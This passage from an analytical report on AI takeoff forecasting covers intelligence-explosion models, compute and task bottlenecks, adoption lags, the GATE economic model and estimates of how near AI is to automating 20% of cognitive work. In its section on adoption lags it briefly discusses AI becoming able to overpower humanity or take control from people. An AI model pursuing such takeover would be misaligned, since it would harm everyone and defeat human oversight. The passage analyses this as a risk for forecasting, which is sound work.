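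Crossing the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if the low-level code that performs calculations on chips already runs at half its maximum efficiency, AI can at most double that efficiency. AI might also speed up one part of model training until another part accounts for nearly all the cost. In a METR test that they describe, AI agents found cheap ways to speed up the training of a small language model, but their progress roughly levelled off once spending reached a few thousand dollars per attempt.

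### Why the results differ

The three main calculations can all be right, because they concern different situations.

| Source | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI does all AI research and the stock of chips is fixed | 30–60% chance of a software intelligence explosion |
| Tadepalli | AI does a growing share of research, with capability and efficiency responding to research as they have recently | An explosion in 49% of simulations |
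| Cunningham and colleagues | AI helps as much as it has since early 2025 | About 9% per point, below the 15% threshold |

A feedback loop that is too weak to sustain the acceleration today can become strong enough once AI does more of the research. Tadepalli's condition describes where the trend eventually leads but gives no date.

All three depend on how fast software improves compared with research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put that ratio at 1, and Tadepalli's baseline is 1.07. Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 is also close, although they adjusted the historical ratio to reach it. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the estimates rely on some of the same studies of algorithmic progress.

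Fully automating AI research is not enough to make the acceleration sustain itself. In the example with returns of 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, even though AI does all the research from the first day. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion therefore also needs the premise that returns are high enough.

The acceleration can also sustain itself without full automation, at least in Tadepalli's model, where people always keep some share of the tasks. Under the model's baseline assumptions, each doubling of cumulative research effort shrinks that share by a factor of about 2.5. This raises the limit that human work places on research output about 11-fold, when a doubling would be enough, so the limit rises faster than research gets harder.

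The steady-growth case from Aghion and colleagues fixes the fraction of the remaining tasks that AI takes over each year. In Tadepalli's model, that fraction depends on how much AI has improved, so faster progress also brings faster automation.

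## Checking for bottlenecks in research

High returns to software research speed up progress only if extra AI labour gets more research done. It may not, because thousands of automated researchers might have to share the same chips, wait for the same training run, or leave the hardest tasks to people.

### Experiment compute

Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas. AI could propose a thousand new training methods in a day, but someone still has to run models to find out which ones work. If thinking cannot replace experiments, adding AI researchers only makes the wait for chips longer. A company would show signs of this bottleneck if its AI labour kept growing but its software improved no faster.

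*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines AI companies' spending for evidence of bottlenecks, using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When computation becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, a company that can easily replace one with the other buys much more computation per researcher. The strength of that response gives the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, the chips eventually limit progress.

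Their two estimates disagree completely. The elasticity was 2.58 when they counted calculations, but −0.10 when they counted how many experiments close in size to the largest training run a company could afford. (A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero.)

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose researchers' pay stays the same, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, and the largest training run uses 1,000 times as many calculations, so a full-size experiment costs 100 times as much. Suppose also that computation takes up a growing share of the research budget. If research depends on the number of calculations, companies are buying so much more of a cheaper input that their total spending on it rises, which suggests that computation is replacing researchers. If research depends on full-size experiments,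 companies are spending more on an input that has become expensive, which suggests that they can't do without it.

Whether a software intelligence explosion is possible depends largely on which of the two models is right. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion depends on the returns to software research, but if it is below 1, an explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find. If that were so, a fixed team of people could set off an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

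Neither estimate is strong. The first uses better data, but adding the size of the largest training run changed the result, which should not have happened if that model were correct. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computation differently. The second has a more basic problem: they had no yearly figures for research computation, so they assumed it was always a third of training computation. This fixes the number of full-size experiments a company could run, but the second estimate depends on that number varying.

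In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of such records will not settle the question, because counts of papers and staff miss ideas from other fields and from universities. They estimate that companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on computation. In a model with an elasticity of 1, doubling AI labour without adding chips then raises research input by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is 1.26. They suggest testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computation budgets and comparing how much each discovers. They also suggest checking whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, although few organisations could afford the largest tests.

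Some evidence suggests that small runs are a poor substitute for large ones. Josephson (2025) reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computation to find and confirm.

Davidson gives the main replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). More efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips, but not more full-size experiments, since the largest training run also grows in effective compute. Davidson points out, though, that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past ten years, even though the world could run fewer and fewer full-size experiments because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity near zero, because with such a low elasticity extra researchers could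 not have made up for the missing experiments.

He also converts each elasticity into a maximum speed. The next table extends his calculation to limited amounts of AI labour. It shows how many times faster software progress becomes if the stock of chips is fixed and computation and labour initially matter equally.

| Research labour compared with today | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.71 | Elasticity 0.83 | Elasticity 1 |
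|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 2.0 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 2.0 | 5.7 | 32 | No limit |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and equipment run from about 0.45 to 0.87 for the wider economy, and one for American manufacturing is 0.7. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is between 0.83 and 1. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to equipment varied only about twofold, and they measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop failing ones early and use smaller models. Davidson finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible.

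Within his range, he expects the elasticity to make little difference until there is about 100,000 times as much research labour. That threshold seems too high, since the last two columns already differ threefold at 1,000 times as much labour. The maximum also depends on computation's initial share of research. If that share is two-thirds, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, the maximum at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that, even with these limits, better software alone could raise effective compute by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year.

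### Tasks AI cannot do

Even with unlimited chips, the few research tasks that still need people might limit how much AI labour can speed up research. These tasks are the weak links in the earlier task models.

Suppose no task can make up for another, and AI takes over 95% of the work of 100 researchers. If all 100 move to the one remaining task, which five of them did before, it gets 20 times as much labour:

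largest increase in output = 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times

A million more AI researchers would not raise this limit. The limit also assumes that everyone is equally good at the remaining task. If that task is choosing research directions, and the 95 newcomers are half as productive as the five specialists, together they do the work of 52.5 specialists and the limit falls to 10.5. If nobody else can help, output does not increase at all. By contrast, at the elasticity of two-thirds in Davidson's 2023 model, output could grow up to 8,000-fold with the same 5% remaining.

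Signs of this bottleneck would include people spending nearly all their time on a few tasks, such as reviewing results, while finished AI work waits for them. Economic history suggests that such bottlenecks matter. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as quickly as they did at the tasks they already performed.

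The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that the share of work that needs people can keep shrinking. If it falls from 5% to 1%, the limit rises from 20 times to 100 times. In *Bridging Distant Ideas*, Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026) contrast the weak-link models with a 2026 model by Davidson and three economists, in which growth can still explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads through the tasks quickly enough.

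### Discoveries beyond AI's reach

AI might be able to work on every kind of research task but find only the easier discoveries. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare this to a robot that picks apples quickly but cannot reach the top of the tree. Their model is

share of discoveries left = reach × e^(−human effort − AI effort) + (1 − reach) × e^(−human effort)

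Reach is the share of all discoveries that AI can make. Each effort is the amount spent multiplied by how quickly that spending leads to discoveries. More AI effort shrinks the first term towards zero but doesn't change the second.

Suppose there are 100 possible improvements to an algorithm, AI can reach 60 of them, and people have already found half of those 60 and half of the other 40. The AI quickly finds the remaining 30 within its reach. Running it again finds nothing, because only people can find the last 20. If people were finding a tenth of the remaining improvements each year, they continue to find a tenth of what remains. AI has caused a jump in progress without permanently speeding it up, unlike in the task model, where it multiplies what researchers produce. A better model that can reach 80 improvements would then find 10 of the last 20, causing another jump.

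This bottleneck would show up as quick gains that level off after each new model, with people still making the deeper discoveries. In early 2026, Cunningham and Shetty saw this pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. One method that people invented had reduced it by 21%, while two improvements from AI systems reduced it by about 1.2% and 0.9%. AI systems made larger gains elsewhere, but still mostly through fine adjustments. In a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent tried about 700 changes over two days and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster.

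Cunningham and Shetty give a rough estimate of how far AI could advance a well-optimised algorithm, putting it at about a week of professional work in one place and a month in another. Either way, running two copies of an agent does not double the progress, because both find the same easy improvements.

METR's *Q* (2026) reports that people have since made many discoveries by giving AI generic prompts. For example, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and left the mathematical choices to it. This is strong evidence against the view that AI finds only shallow results. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because a proof takes far fewer resources to check than a new method for training very large models. METR also notes that people may use their expertise to choose the problems, train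 the AI and check its answers.

In the apple-picking model, more capable AI can still sustain an acceleration. For that to happen without human help, each improvement in AI's ability has to bring enough new discoveries within reach to make the next improvement larger. If ability means the length of task AI can complete, each doubling of that length must lead to more than one further doubling. Whether this happens depends on how many discoveries lie just beyond AI's current reach, which nobody has measured.

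Firms might also choose easier research even if AI could do harder work. In the model of Bazzichi and colleagues, AI helps firms combine distant ideas, but it also helps their rivals replace the resulting products sooner. Above a certain level of automation, firms may therefore prefer small, safe improvements.

### Data for learning new methods

AI also needs data to learn how to do research. Little existing data demonstrates good research judgement, so Forethought considers this shortage a plausible obstacle to automating AI research in the first place.

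Once AI makes many of the discoveries, training data about new methods also becomes scarce. Today's models learned about existing methods from millions of explanations and examples that people wrote. A method that AI invented last week has no such material, so AI may understand it poorly. AI companies also improve their data by paying experts to demonstrate their skills, but they can't do this for skills that no person has. A sign of this problem would be AI that works well with familiar methods but struggles with its own inventions.

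Forethought replies that AI can create its own examples and exercises. Creating them would slow every step, but each step could still be faster than the last. In the earlier example with returns of 1.3, the first three doublings of software took 30, 26 and 22 days. If each took 50% longer, they would take 45, 38 and 33 days. The reply depends on the slowdown staying roughly constant. If new methods became harder to teach each time, the steps could stop getting shorter.

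### The time each round takes

Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to get from one AI system to the improved system that it helps to build. It ranges from seconds for a better set of instructions and tools around a model, to months for a better training method, to decades for a new way of manufacturing chips.

The generation time determines whether growth can head towards a vertical asymptote, meaning that it would reach infinity by a fixed date. If the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before, the total is

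12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

If the first round of research takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into two years. Even if each round brings only the same fixed improvement, the total is infinite. But if no round can take less than a month, at most 12 fit into a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. The rounds must also shorten quickly enough. If round n takes 12 ÷ n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds shrink towards zero too slowly, because their total length grows without limit.

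Even if the generation time cannot approach zero, as Ord expects, growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each round takes three months and squares the AI's ability on some scale. Starting from 2, ability rises to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536 within a year. This is double-exponential growth, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially, but ability is still finite on every date. In continuous form, the equation is

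growth per unit of time = constant × ability × log(ability)

This middle case could arise if ability stands for the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity grows in proportion to the logarithm of that number. Continuous models produce it only under narrow conditions, but Ord argues that it becomes the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth once rounds have a minimum length.

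Four three-month rounds that each raise effective compute tenfold would cross a gap of four orders of magnitude in a year, even if growth did not speed up from round to round. Ord suggests that companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped shrinking while AI labour kept growing, time would probably have become a bottleneck.

Training a new model from scratch is the most obvious obstacle to shorter rounds. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before research runs twice as fast. Halving the length of a whole round also requires halving the training time. A company can do this by using one more doubling to shorten the training run instead of making the model smarter. It then needs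 six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

This assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. Retraining matters more if AI takes over research suddenly, when training runs still take about three months. The next table shows how long software takes to become infinitely good in Forethought's simple model.

| Doublings of software needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
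|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Ord's argument implies that software could never reach that endpoint if training has a minimum length, so the ratios between the columns are more useful than the totals. Retraining makes the process two to four times as long. Better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways of running a model avoid this delay because they don't need a new training run, but Ord expects such gains to run out quickly if the model stays the same.

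### Which limits matter early and late

The earlier worked example, in which AI's share of research rises evenly from 20% to 100% over 4 OOMs, helps show when experiment compute matters. The last column below adds this compute as a separate input that initially accounts for half of research, with an elasticity of 0.71. The example assumes that AI only keeps up with the people it replaces, so research labour grows by the smallest factor, 1 ÷ (1 − AI's share).

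| Part of the gap | AI's share of research | No compute bottleneck | With a compute bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OOM | 20% to 40% | 1.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Second OOM | 40% to 60% | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| Third OOM | 60% to 80% | 0.6 years | 1.2 years |
| Fourth OOM | 80% to 100% | 0.2 years | 0.8 years |
| Whole gap | | 3.2 years | 5.1 years |

With the bottleneck, the first OOM takes about 20% longer and the last takes almost four times as long. The exact elasticity matters less than the dispute over it suggests. The crossing takes 4.8 years at an elasticity of 1 and 5.6 years at 0.5. Only an elasticity near zero, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, would lengthen it to about 8 years, the time it would take without AI's help. More AI labour would shorten the crossing but also make the elasticity matter more.

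Training time also matters mainly near the end. The first OOM would take long enough to fit several three-month training runs, even without a compute bottleneck, but the last would take only about ten weeks, less than one run.

Early in the interval, the main limits are AI's weaknesses. People still do most of the research because AI lacks some of the skills, has little data to learn research judgement from, or cannot make the deeper discoveries. Better models reduce these weaknesses, so the weaknesses slow early progress more than they restrict its eventual speed.

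The last few research tasks add little to the time it takes to cross the gap, as the earlier example showed. But they are also cognitive tasks in the economy, so AI cannot reach the 100% milestone until it can do them too.

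## Estimating how far the wider economy lags behind AI research

AI could become able to do nearly all cognitive work while most of the economy still runs as before. Other work may take longer than research to come within AI's reach, and organisations may then take years to hand it over. A forecaster can estimate the two delays separately and add them:

lag behind AI research = extra time until AI can do other work + time until organisations use it

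Suppose AI could do half of AI research in 2030 and half of the economy's cognitive tasks in 2031, and organisations take four years to adopt it. The economy then lags AI research by five years, but only one of those years comes from a difference in what AI can do.

### Why organisations take time to use AI

The 20% milestone allows organisations a year to adjust, assuming they make it a priority, which many won't. A hospital might need only ten months to connect an AI system to its records and retrain its staff, but take six years because it has a long purchasing process and patients who object. Davidson would count only the ten months towards his milestone, because the rest of the delay isn't strictly necessary.

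Rules can lengthen the actual delay by requiring a person to do or approve certain work. Physical tasks lengthen it too. AI may work out why a boiler has failed, but until there are capable robots, a person still has to replace the part and the customer has to pay for that person's time.

AI companies face fewer of these obstacles when they use their own models, which they can do before selling them. Davidson also expected short delays in chip production, since it, like AI research, does not deal directly with the public. But Cunningham and colleagues note that regulation or slow adoption could keep people in research jobs even after AI can do their work equally well at the same cost.

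Developers also choose which skills to work on. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* predicts that for a year or two, publicly available models will perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because developers' best staff will be working on skills that speed up research.

The delay may also shrink as AI improves, since a more capable system needs less help from the people around it. This affects how fast AI's impact grows:

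time between levels of use = time between levels of ability + lag at the end − lag at the start

If AI's abilities go from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks in three years, and the lag falls from three and a half years to one, actual use goes from 20% to 100% in six months. Davidson's guess that actual use will take about ten years to go from 20% to more than 95% of tasks implies instead that the lag grows by roughly seven years between the early tasks and the last ones. The lag could shrink because better AI makes the technical adjustment easier, or grow because people may be most cautious about the last tasks.

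### How adoption lags reorder the milestones

Slow adoption can reverse the order in which milestones arrive. In the Full Takeoff Model, which has no adoption lag, AI adds $10 trillion a year to world output well before it is capable of killing everyone. Davidson expected the real gap to be many years shorter, and thought the capability to kill everyone could plausibly come first.

The two illustrative timelines below differ only in the adoption lag. In both, AI's abilities reach the 100% milestone three years after the 20% milestone, and AI becomes able to overpower humanity slightly before it can do every cognitive task, as Davidson expected.

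| Date | Two-year adoption lag | Eight-year adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | AI could add $10 trillion a year | AI could add $10 trillion a year |
| January 2032 | **AI actually adds $10 trillion a year** | |
| July 2032 | AI could overpower humanity | AI could overpower humanity |
| January 2033 | AI could do all cognitive tasks | AI could do all cognitive tasks |
| January 2038 | | **AI actually adds $10 trillion a year** |

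The time between the large economic effect and the danger is

warning time = time between the two abilities − adoption lag

With a two-year lag, this is 2.5 − 2, or six months. With an eight-year lag, it is 2.5 − 8, or minus five and a half years, and the economy in July 2032 would be using AI only as widely as the abilities of July 2024 allowed. Someone who waited for AI to transform the economy before preparing for the danger would have a little time with the two-year lag and none with the eight-year lag.

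A slower takeoff does not necessarily give more warning. If AI's abilities took ten years to go from 20% to 100%, and the danger again arrived five-sixths of the way through, it would arrive eight years and four months after AI reached 20%. An eight-year adoption lag would reduce the warning to four months.

The example uses a fixed lag, but Davidson thought AI well above human level might remove it, either by speeding up deployment or by taking control from people. Suppose that from January 2033 AI needs only one more year to finish the rollout. The $10 trillion milestone then moves from 2038 to January 2034, which is still 18 months after AI could overpower humanity. Most of AI's economic impact would arrive suddenly and too late to serve as a warning.

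Slow adoption might also delay AI's abilities, because companies that earn less from AI have less to spend on chips. But the effect would have to be very large to restore the original order. Even if it doubled the time between the two abilities to five years, AI could overpower humanity in January 2035, three years before the economic milestone in the eight-year case. Delays inside AI companies matter more, because they slow the research itself.

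The order can also differ between industries. Davidson thought competition might shorten delays in strategically important fields. An army that fears a rival's AI may adopt its own within months, while a tax office may take a decade. Total output would then be a poor measure of how much power AI already had.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

The wider economy may also lag because AI cannot yet do the work outside AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad capabilities that produce other goods and services. The research feedback loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve faster at making AI training cheaper than at running a school or negotiating a contract.

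A system being good only at AI research affects a forecast differently from slow adoption. A capable system can reach the milestone "could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks" even if nobody uses it, but a system that is good only at AI research may not reach it.

Cunningham and colleagues give a condition for each kind of acceleration. The strength of the research loop is the percentage by which the rate of algorithmic improvement rises when algorithms become 1% more efficient. The pass-through is the percentage by which broad capabilities rise with the same 1% gain in efficiency.

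algorithms keep accelerating if: strength of the loop > 1

broad capabilities keep accelerating if: strength of the loop + change in pass-through > 1

The change in pass-through is the percentage by which pass-through rises or falls for each 1% gain in efficiency. Economists call this a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity changes.

Suppose the loop has a strength of 1.2 and the change in pass-through is −0.3. Each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, its growth rate rises by about 15%, because 2^0.2 is about 1.15. But the pass-through falls by about 19%, because 2^−0.3 is about 0.81. Broad capabilities then grow at about 0.93 times their previous rate (1.15 × 0.81), so AI's progress at other work slows down even though algorithmic progress is accelerating.

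This could happen if larger training runs were enough for AI to surpass people at improving algorithms but other work lacked suitable training data. Cunningham and colleagues find this plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. But they argue that the pass-through has stayed roughly constant for AI capabilities in general. That is some evidence against a growing split, though they measure capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which may miss the kinds of work where AI is falling behind.

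They also call the clean division a strong simplification. A narrow acceleration would probably include anything with easily checked answers, such as much of mathematics and programming, and the gains might eventually spread to other work. Programmers would then see the effects early even if most other people did not.

The length of the interval from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks depends mostly on when AI's broad capabilities fall behind its ability to do AI research. If this happens before AI can do 20% of tasks, the interval starts late and could still be short. If it happens afterwards, the interval gets longer, because the hardest tasks outside research gain little from better algorithms.

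### How the economy feeds back into AI progress

Adoption also funds AI research. More capable AI produces more output, and some of the proceeds buy chips and data that make AI more capable still. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this already happens within individual AI companies, whose growing revenue pays for more chips even though AI has not yet transformed the wider economy. The feedback through the whole economy's output is slower because it depends on ordinary businesses adopting AI.

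*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the research and economic loops in one model. The research loops connect several fields, since better software provides more AI labour for designing chips, and better chips provide more for writing software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more chips and more research. Growth in this model is explosive, meaning faster than exponential, if the two kinds of loop together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

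In an ordinary economy, a firm can buy more machines, but each extra machine helps less if the number of workers stays the same. In the model, once AI can do some of the workers' tasks, buying chips also adds labour. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) give a simple form of the condition in an earlier version, the slides *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion*. They multiply AI's share of the tasks in each sector by a weight and add the results. Growth is explosive if the total is above one.

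| Sector | Weight | Source of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goods and services | 1 | Labour's share of income (0.6) ÷ (1 − capital's share of 0.4) |
| General research | 0.5 | Returns to research of 0.32 ÷ (1 − 0.4) |
| AI software research | 1 | Returns to software research of about 1 |
| Chip research | 5 | Returns to chip research of about 5 |

The returns are the same measure as in the earlier test for self-sustaining acceleration. With these weights, a few combinations give the following totals.

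| Tasks that AI does | Total |
|---|---|
| 5% in every sector | 0.4 |
| 13.3% in every sector | 1.0 |
| All software research and nothing else | 1.0 |
| All software research and 5% in the other sectors | 1.3 |

Fully automating software research just reaches the threshold on its own, so a little automation elsewhere is enough to pass it. That additional automation adds 0.3, of which 0.25 comes from automating 5% of tasks in chip research.

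The 2026 calibration in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, gives a similar threshold of 13% of tasks if AI automates every sector equally. They estimate that automating 8% would double long-run growth. They now find that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in goods production, up from five times in the slides. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of tasks in other sectors led to a singularity within six years, meaning that output in the model reaches infinity by a fixed date, which real output cannot do.

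The 13% threshold is lower than the 20% at which Davidson's clock starts. But the threshold refers to tasks AI actually does, and adoption may come years after AI becomes able to do them, so growth would not necessarily explode before the clock started. Growth also would not become fast as soon as the threshold was crossed, since an economy just above it could take many decades to reach the singularity.

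The low threshold depends heavily on assuming an elasticity of substitution of 1, which leaves out weak links. At that elasticity, if AI does 5% of a sector's tasks and the amount of AI labour grows a millionfold, the sector's effective labour doubles, because 1,000,000^0.05 is about 2. With the elasticity of two-thirds from Davidson's 2023 model, even unlimited AI labour on 5% of tasks would raise effective labour by only 17%.

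Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks matter. They show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, but their six-year simulation leaves bottlenecks out. They call their result "a statement about possibility". The simulation also omits the time needed to build things and the cost of expanding production quickly, according to the 2025 slides. Both matter a great deal over six years, so the six-year figure is better evidence that the loops reinforce each other than that they would work that quickly.

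In the slides, Davidson and colleagues also consider a historical objection. Tractors produced more food, food supported more people, and more people invented better tractors, yet farm automation did not cause explosive growth. They reply that diminishing returns are weaker for chips and software than for most technology, that other limits may have held growth back, and that farming may have put the world on a path towards explosive growth. The last reply implies that centuries could pass between meeting the condition and noticing the result, so knowing that the condition is met is little help in forecasting dates.

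### Epoch AI's GATE model

Another way to estimate the economic side is to simulate investment and automation together. Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which *GATE* (2025) describes, has three parts:

1. The AI development module converts investment in chips and research into effective compute.
2. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour on each.
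3. The economic module calculates how much people, AI and equipment produce together, and how much of the output goes back into AI.

An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest at each point to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Expanding too quickly costs extra. Users can also choose whether people who lose their tasks move to other work or leave the labour force permanently.

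Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, under the default settings, world output can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI to automate about 50–70% of tasks. For comparison, they cite the economist Daron Acemoglu as expecting AI to raise American output by less than 2% over ten years.

Growth is faster in GATE and in Davidson's simulation than in the model of Jones and Tonetti, mainly because automation depends on effective compute instead of continuing at the pace of past decades. GATE still accounts for weak links, since its default elasticity is about 0.6.

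Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and people cannot move from automated tasks to other ones. Output still grew by 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak, and growth became explosive at around full automation.

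GATE's predictions for particular years are much less convincing. With default settings, it predicts 23% growth in world output in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. Its recommended investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion, about a quarter of world output, because workers earn about $50 trillion a year and reaching full automation sooner would therefore be worth an enormous upfront cost. Actual spending is still below $1 trillion a year. Limiting the benefit to developers and adding investors' uncertainty lowered the recommended investment only to about 15% of output.

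Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, although they accept that investors may see problems that the model leaves out. The difference also makes the growth figures less reliable, because the amount of AI labour at each stage of automation depends on that investment.

GATE's main weakness for estimating the lag is that it leaves out the time new technology takes to spread, so a forecaster who uses its growth rates still has to add an adoption lag. It also leaves out the robots needed for manual tasks. *On Not Feeling the AGI* especially criticises the omission of regulatory, legal and social obstacles, because they largely determine what happens if AI does not take off quickly. Some AI researchers instead consider GATE too cautious, because it leaves out productivity gains from research outside AI and does not allow the usual kind of software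 intelligence explosion. The economist Ben Golub called models of this kind "a starting point to argue about", and GATE is most useful for seeing how assumptions about investment and bottlenecks change the result.

### The case that broad automation matters more

In their 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work rather than research, both before and after it surpasses people at everything.

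They start with what research has contributed in the past. American output per worker-hour grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. Private research accounted for about 0.2 percentage points of that, and they estimate that public research added about as much:

(0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 1.9 = about 20%

About half of the growth in productivity came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest came from sources such as better management and learning on the job. American firms invest about $5 trillion a year in equipment and other capital but only about $1 trillion in research. Erdil and Barnett estimate that adding 1% more labour across the economy raises output roughly five times as much as adding 1% more research. Even if research caused all the productivity growth that didn't come from equipment, adding labour would still raise output about twice as much.

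One argument is that research requires most of the skills needed for other jobs. In a supporting analysis of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, abstract reasoning alone was judged enough for six, but for only one of the five most important. The other four involved work such as handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. AI could therefore already have replaced many people in more routine work by the time it could do a researcher's whole job.

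On this view, people would see AI's effects across the economy before AI dramatically sped up science. Waves of job losses would change public opinion and give governments time to respond. This is almost the opposite of the timeline with an eight-year lag, in which AI becomes dangerous before its largest economic effects appear.

The reply in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* accepts that broad automation may add more to output but still argues that AI research will more likely than not be the main driver. The first AI systems able to replace remote workers may be expensive to run, so companies would use them where salaries are highest, and AI researchers are highly paid. Research also rewards exceptional ability more than most jobs do, because one brilliant idea can make up for many failed ones.

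The reply also separates economic value from strategic value. Automating shops and offices might raise output more, but automating research on AI, chips and weapons might give a country more power, so competing governments could put research first. The reply also points out that Erdil and Barnett discuss the software loop but not the chip technology loop.

A reader commenting below the reply adds that the essay gives too little attention to people and AI working together. Erdil and Barnett argue that earlier automation of programming did not cause an explosion in research, but the commenter answers that good AI coding tools were still new and that many organisations had not adopted them. Slow adoption weakens this part of the evidence, because we cannot tell from tools that few people use how much research would speed up if everyone used them.

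In a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, one of the two Epoch AI researchers agreed that AI would eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything. He did not think this counted against the essay, because such AI could still create most of its value outside research.

He is right about value, but value does not show how long takeoff will last. Suppose AI earns 95% of its revenue from ordinary office work and 5% from AI research. The research could still determine how soon the next model arrives and how many more office tasks it can do. The historical figures are also averages for all research, most of which produces better products rather than more labour for further research.

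The argument about skills gives a stronger reason to doubt that AI research will have a long lead. Medical science is a poor comparison because AI researchers do not handle tissue samples, but they do manage long projects and work with other people, as most professionals do. AI research might therefore be only slightly ahead by the end. Even so, broad economic effects would come first only if organisations also adopted AI faster than its abilities grew.

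## Judging how close the economy is to the 20% milestone

Nobody publishes a figure for the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, so forecasters have to infer it from AI companies' revenue, tests on samples of real work, and data on employment and AI use. The resulting estimates range from about 0.2% to over 70%, mainly because the sources measure different things.

### Revenue compared with pay

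In 2023, Davidson used AI revenue to judge how much work AI could automate. Estimates of the AI market then ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion a year, at most 0.2% of the roughly $50 trillion that the world's workers earn annually. Since automating 1% of cognitive tasks would be worth about $500 billion a year, he concluded that AI could readily automate less than 1% of them.

The result for late 2026 is similar. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), which is $68 billion a year at that rate. In December Fortune also relayed a Wall Street Journal report that put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion. Together that gives

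($68 billion + $50 billion) ÷ $50 trillion = 0.24%

Benjamin Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this leaves out Google, whose revenue from its Gemini models is hard to separate from the rest of its business.

Revenue understates the value of AI's work because competition, especially from free models, keeps prices low. In Todd's example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can do a coding task for $0.30 that a person would do for $30. The result depends heavily on how typical that price gap is.

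| Human work replaced per dollar of AI revenue | Implied share of tasks |
|---|---|
| $1 | 0.24% |
| $4 | 0.9% |
| $10 | 2.4% |
| $100 | 24% |

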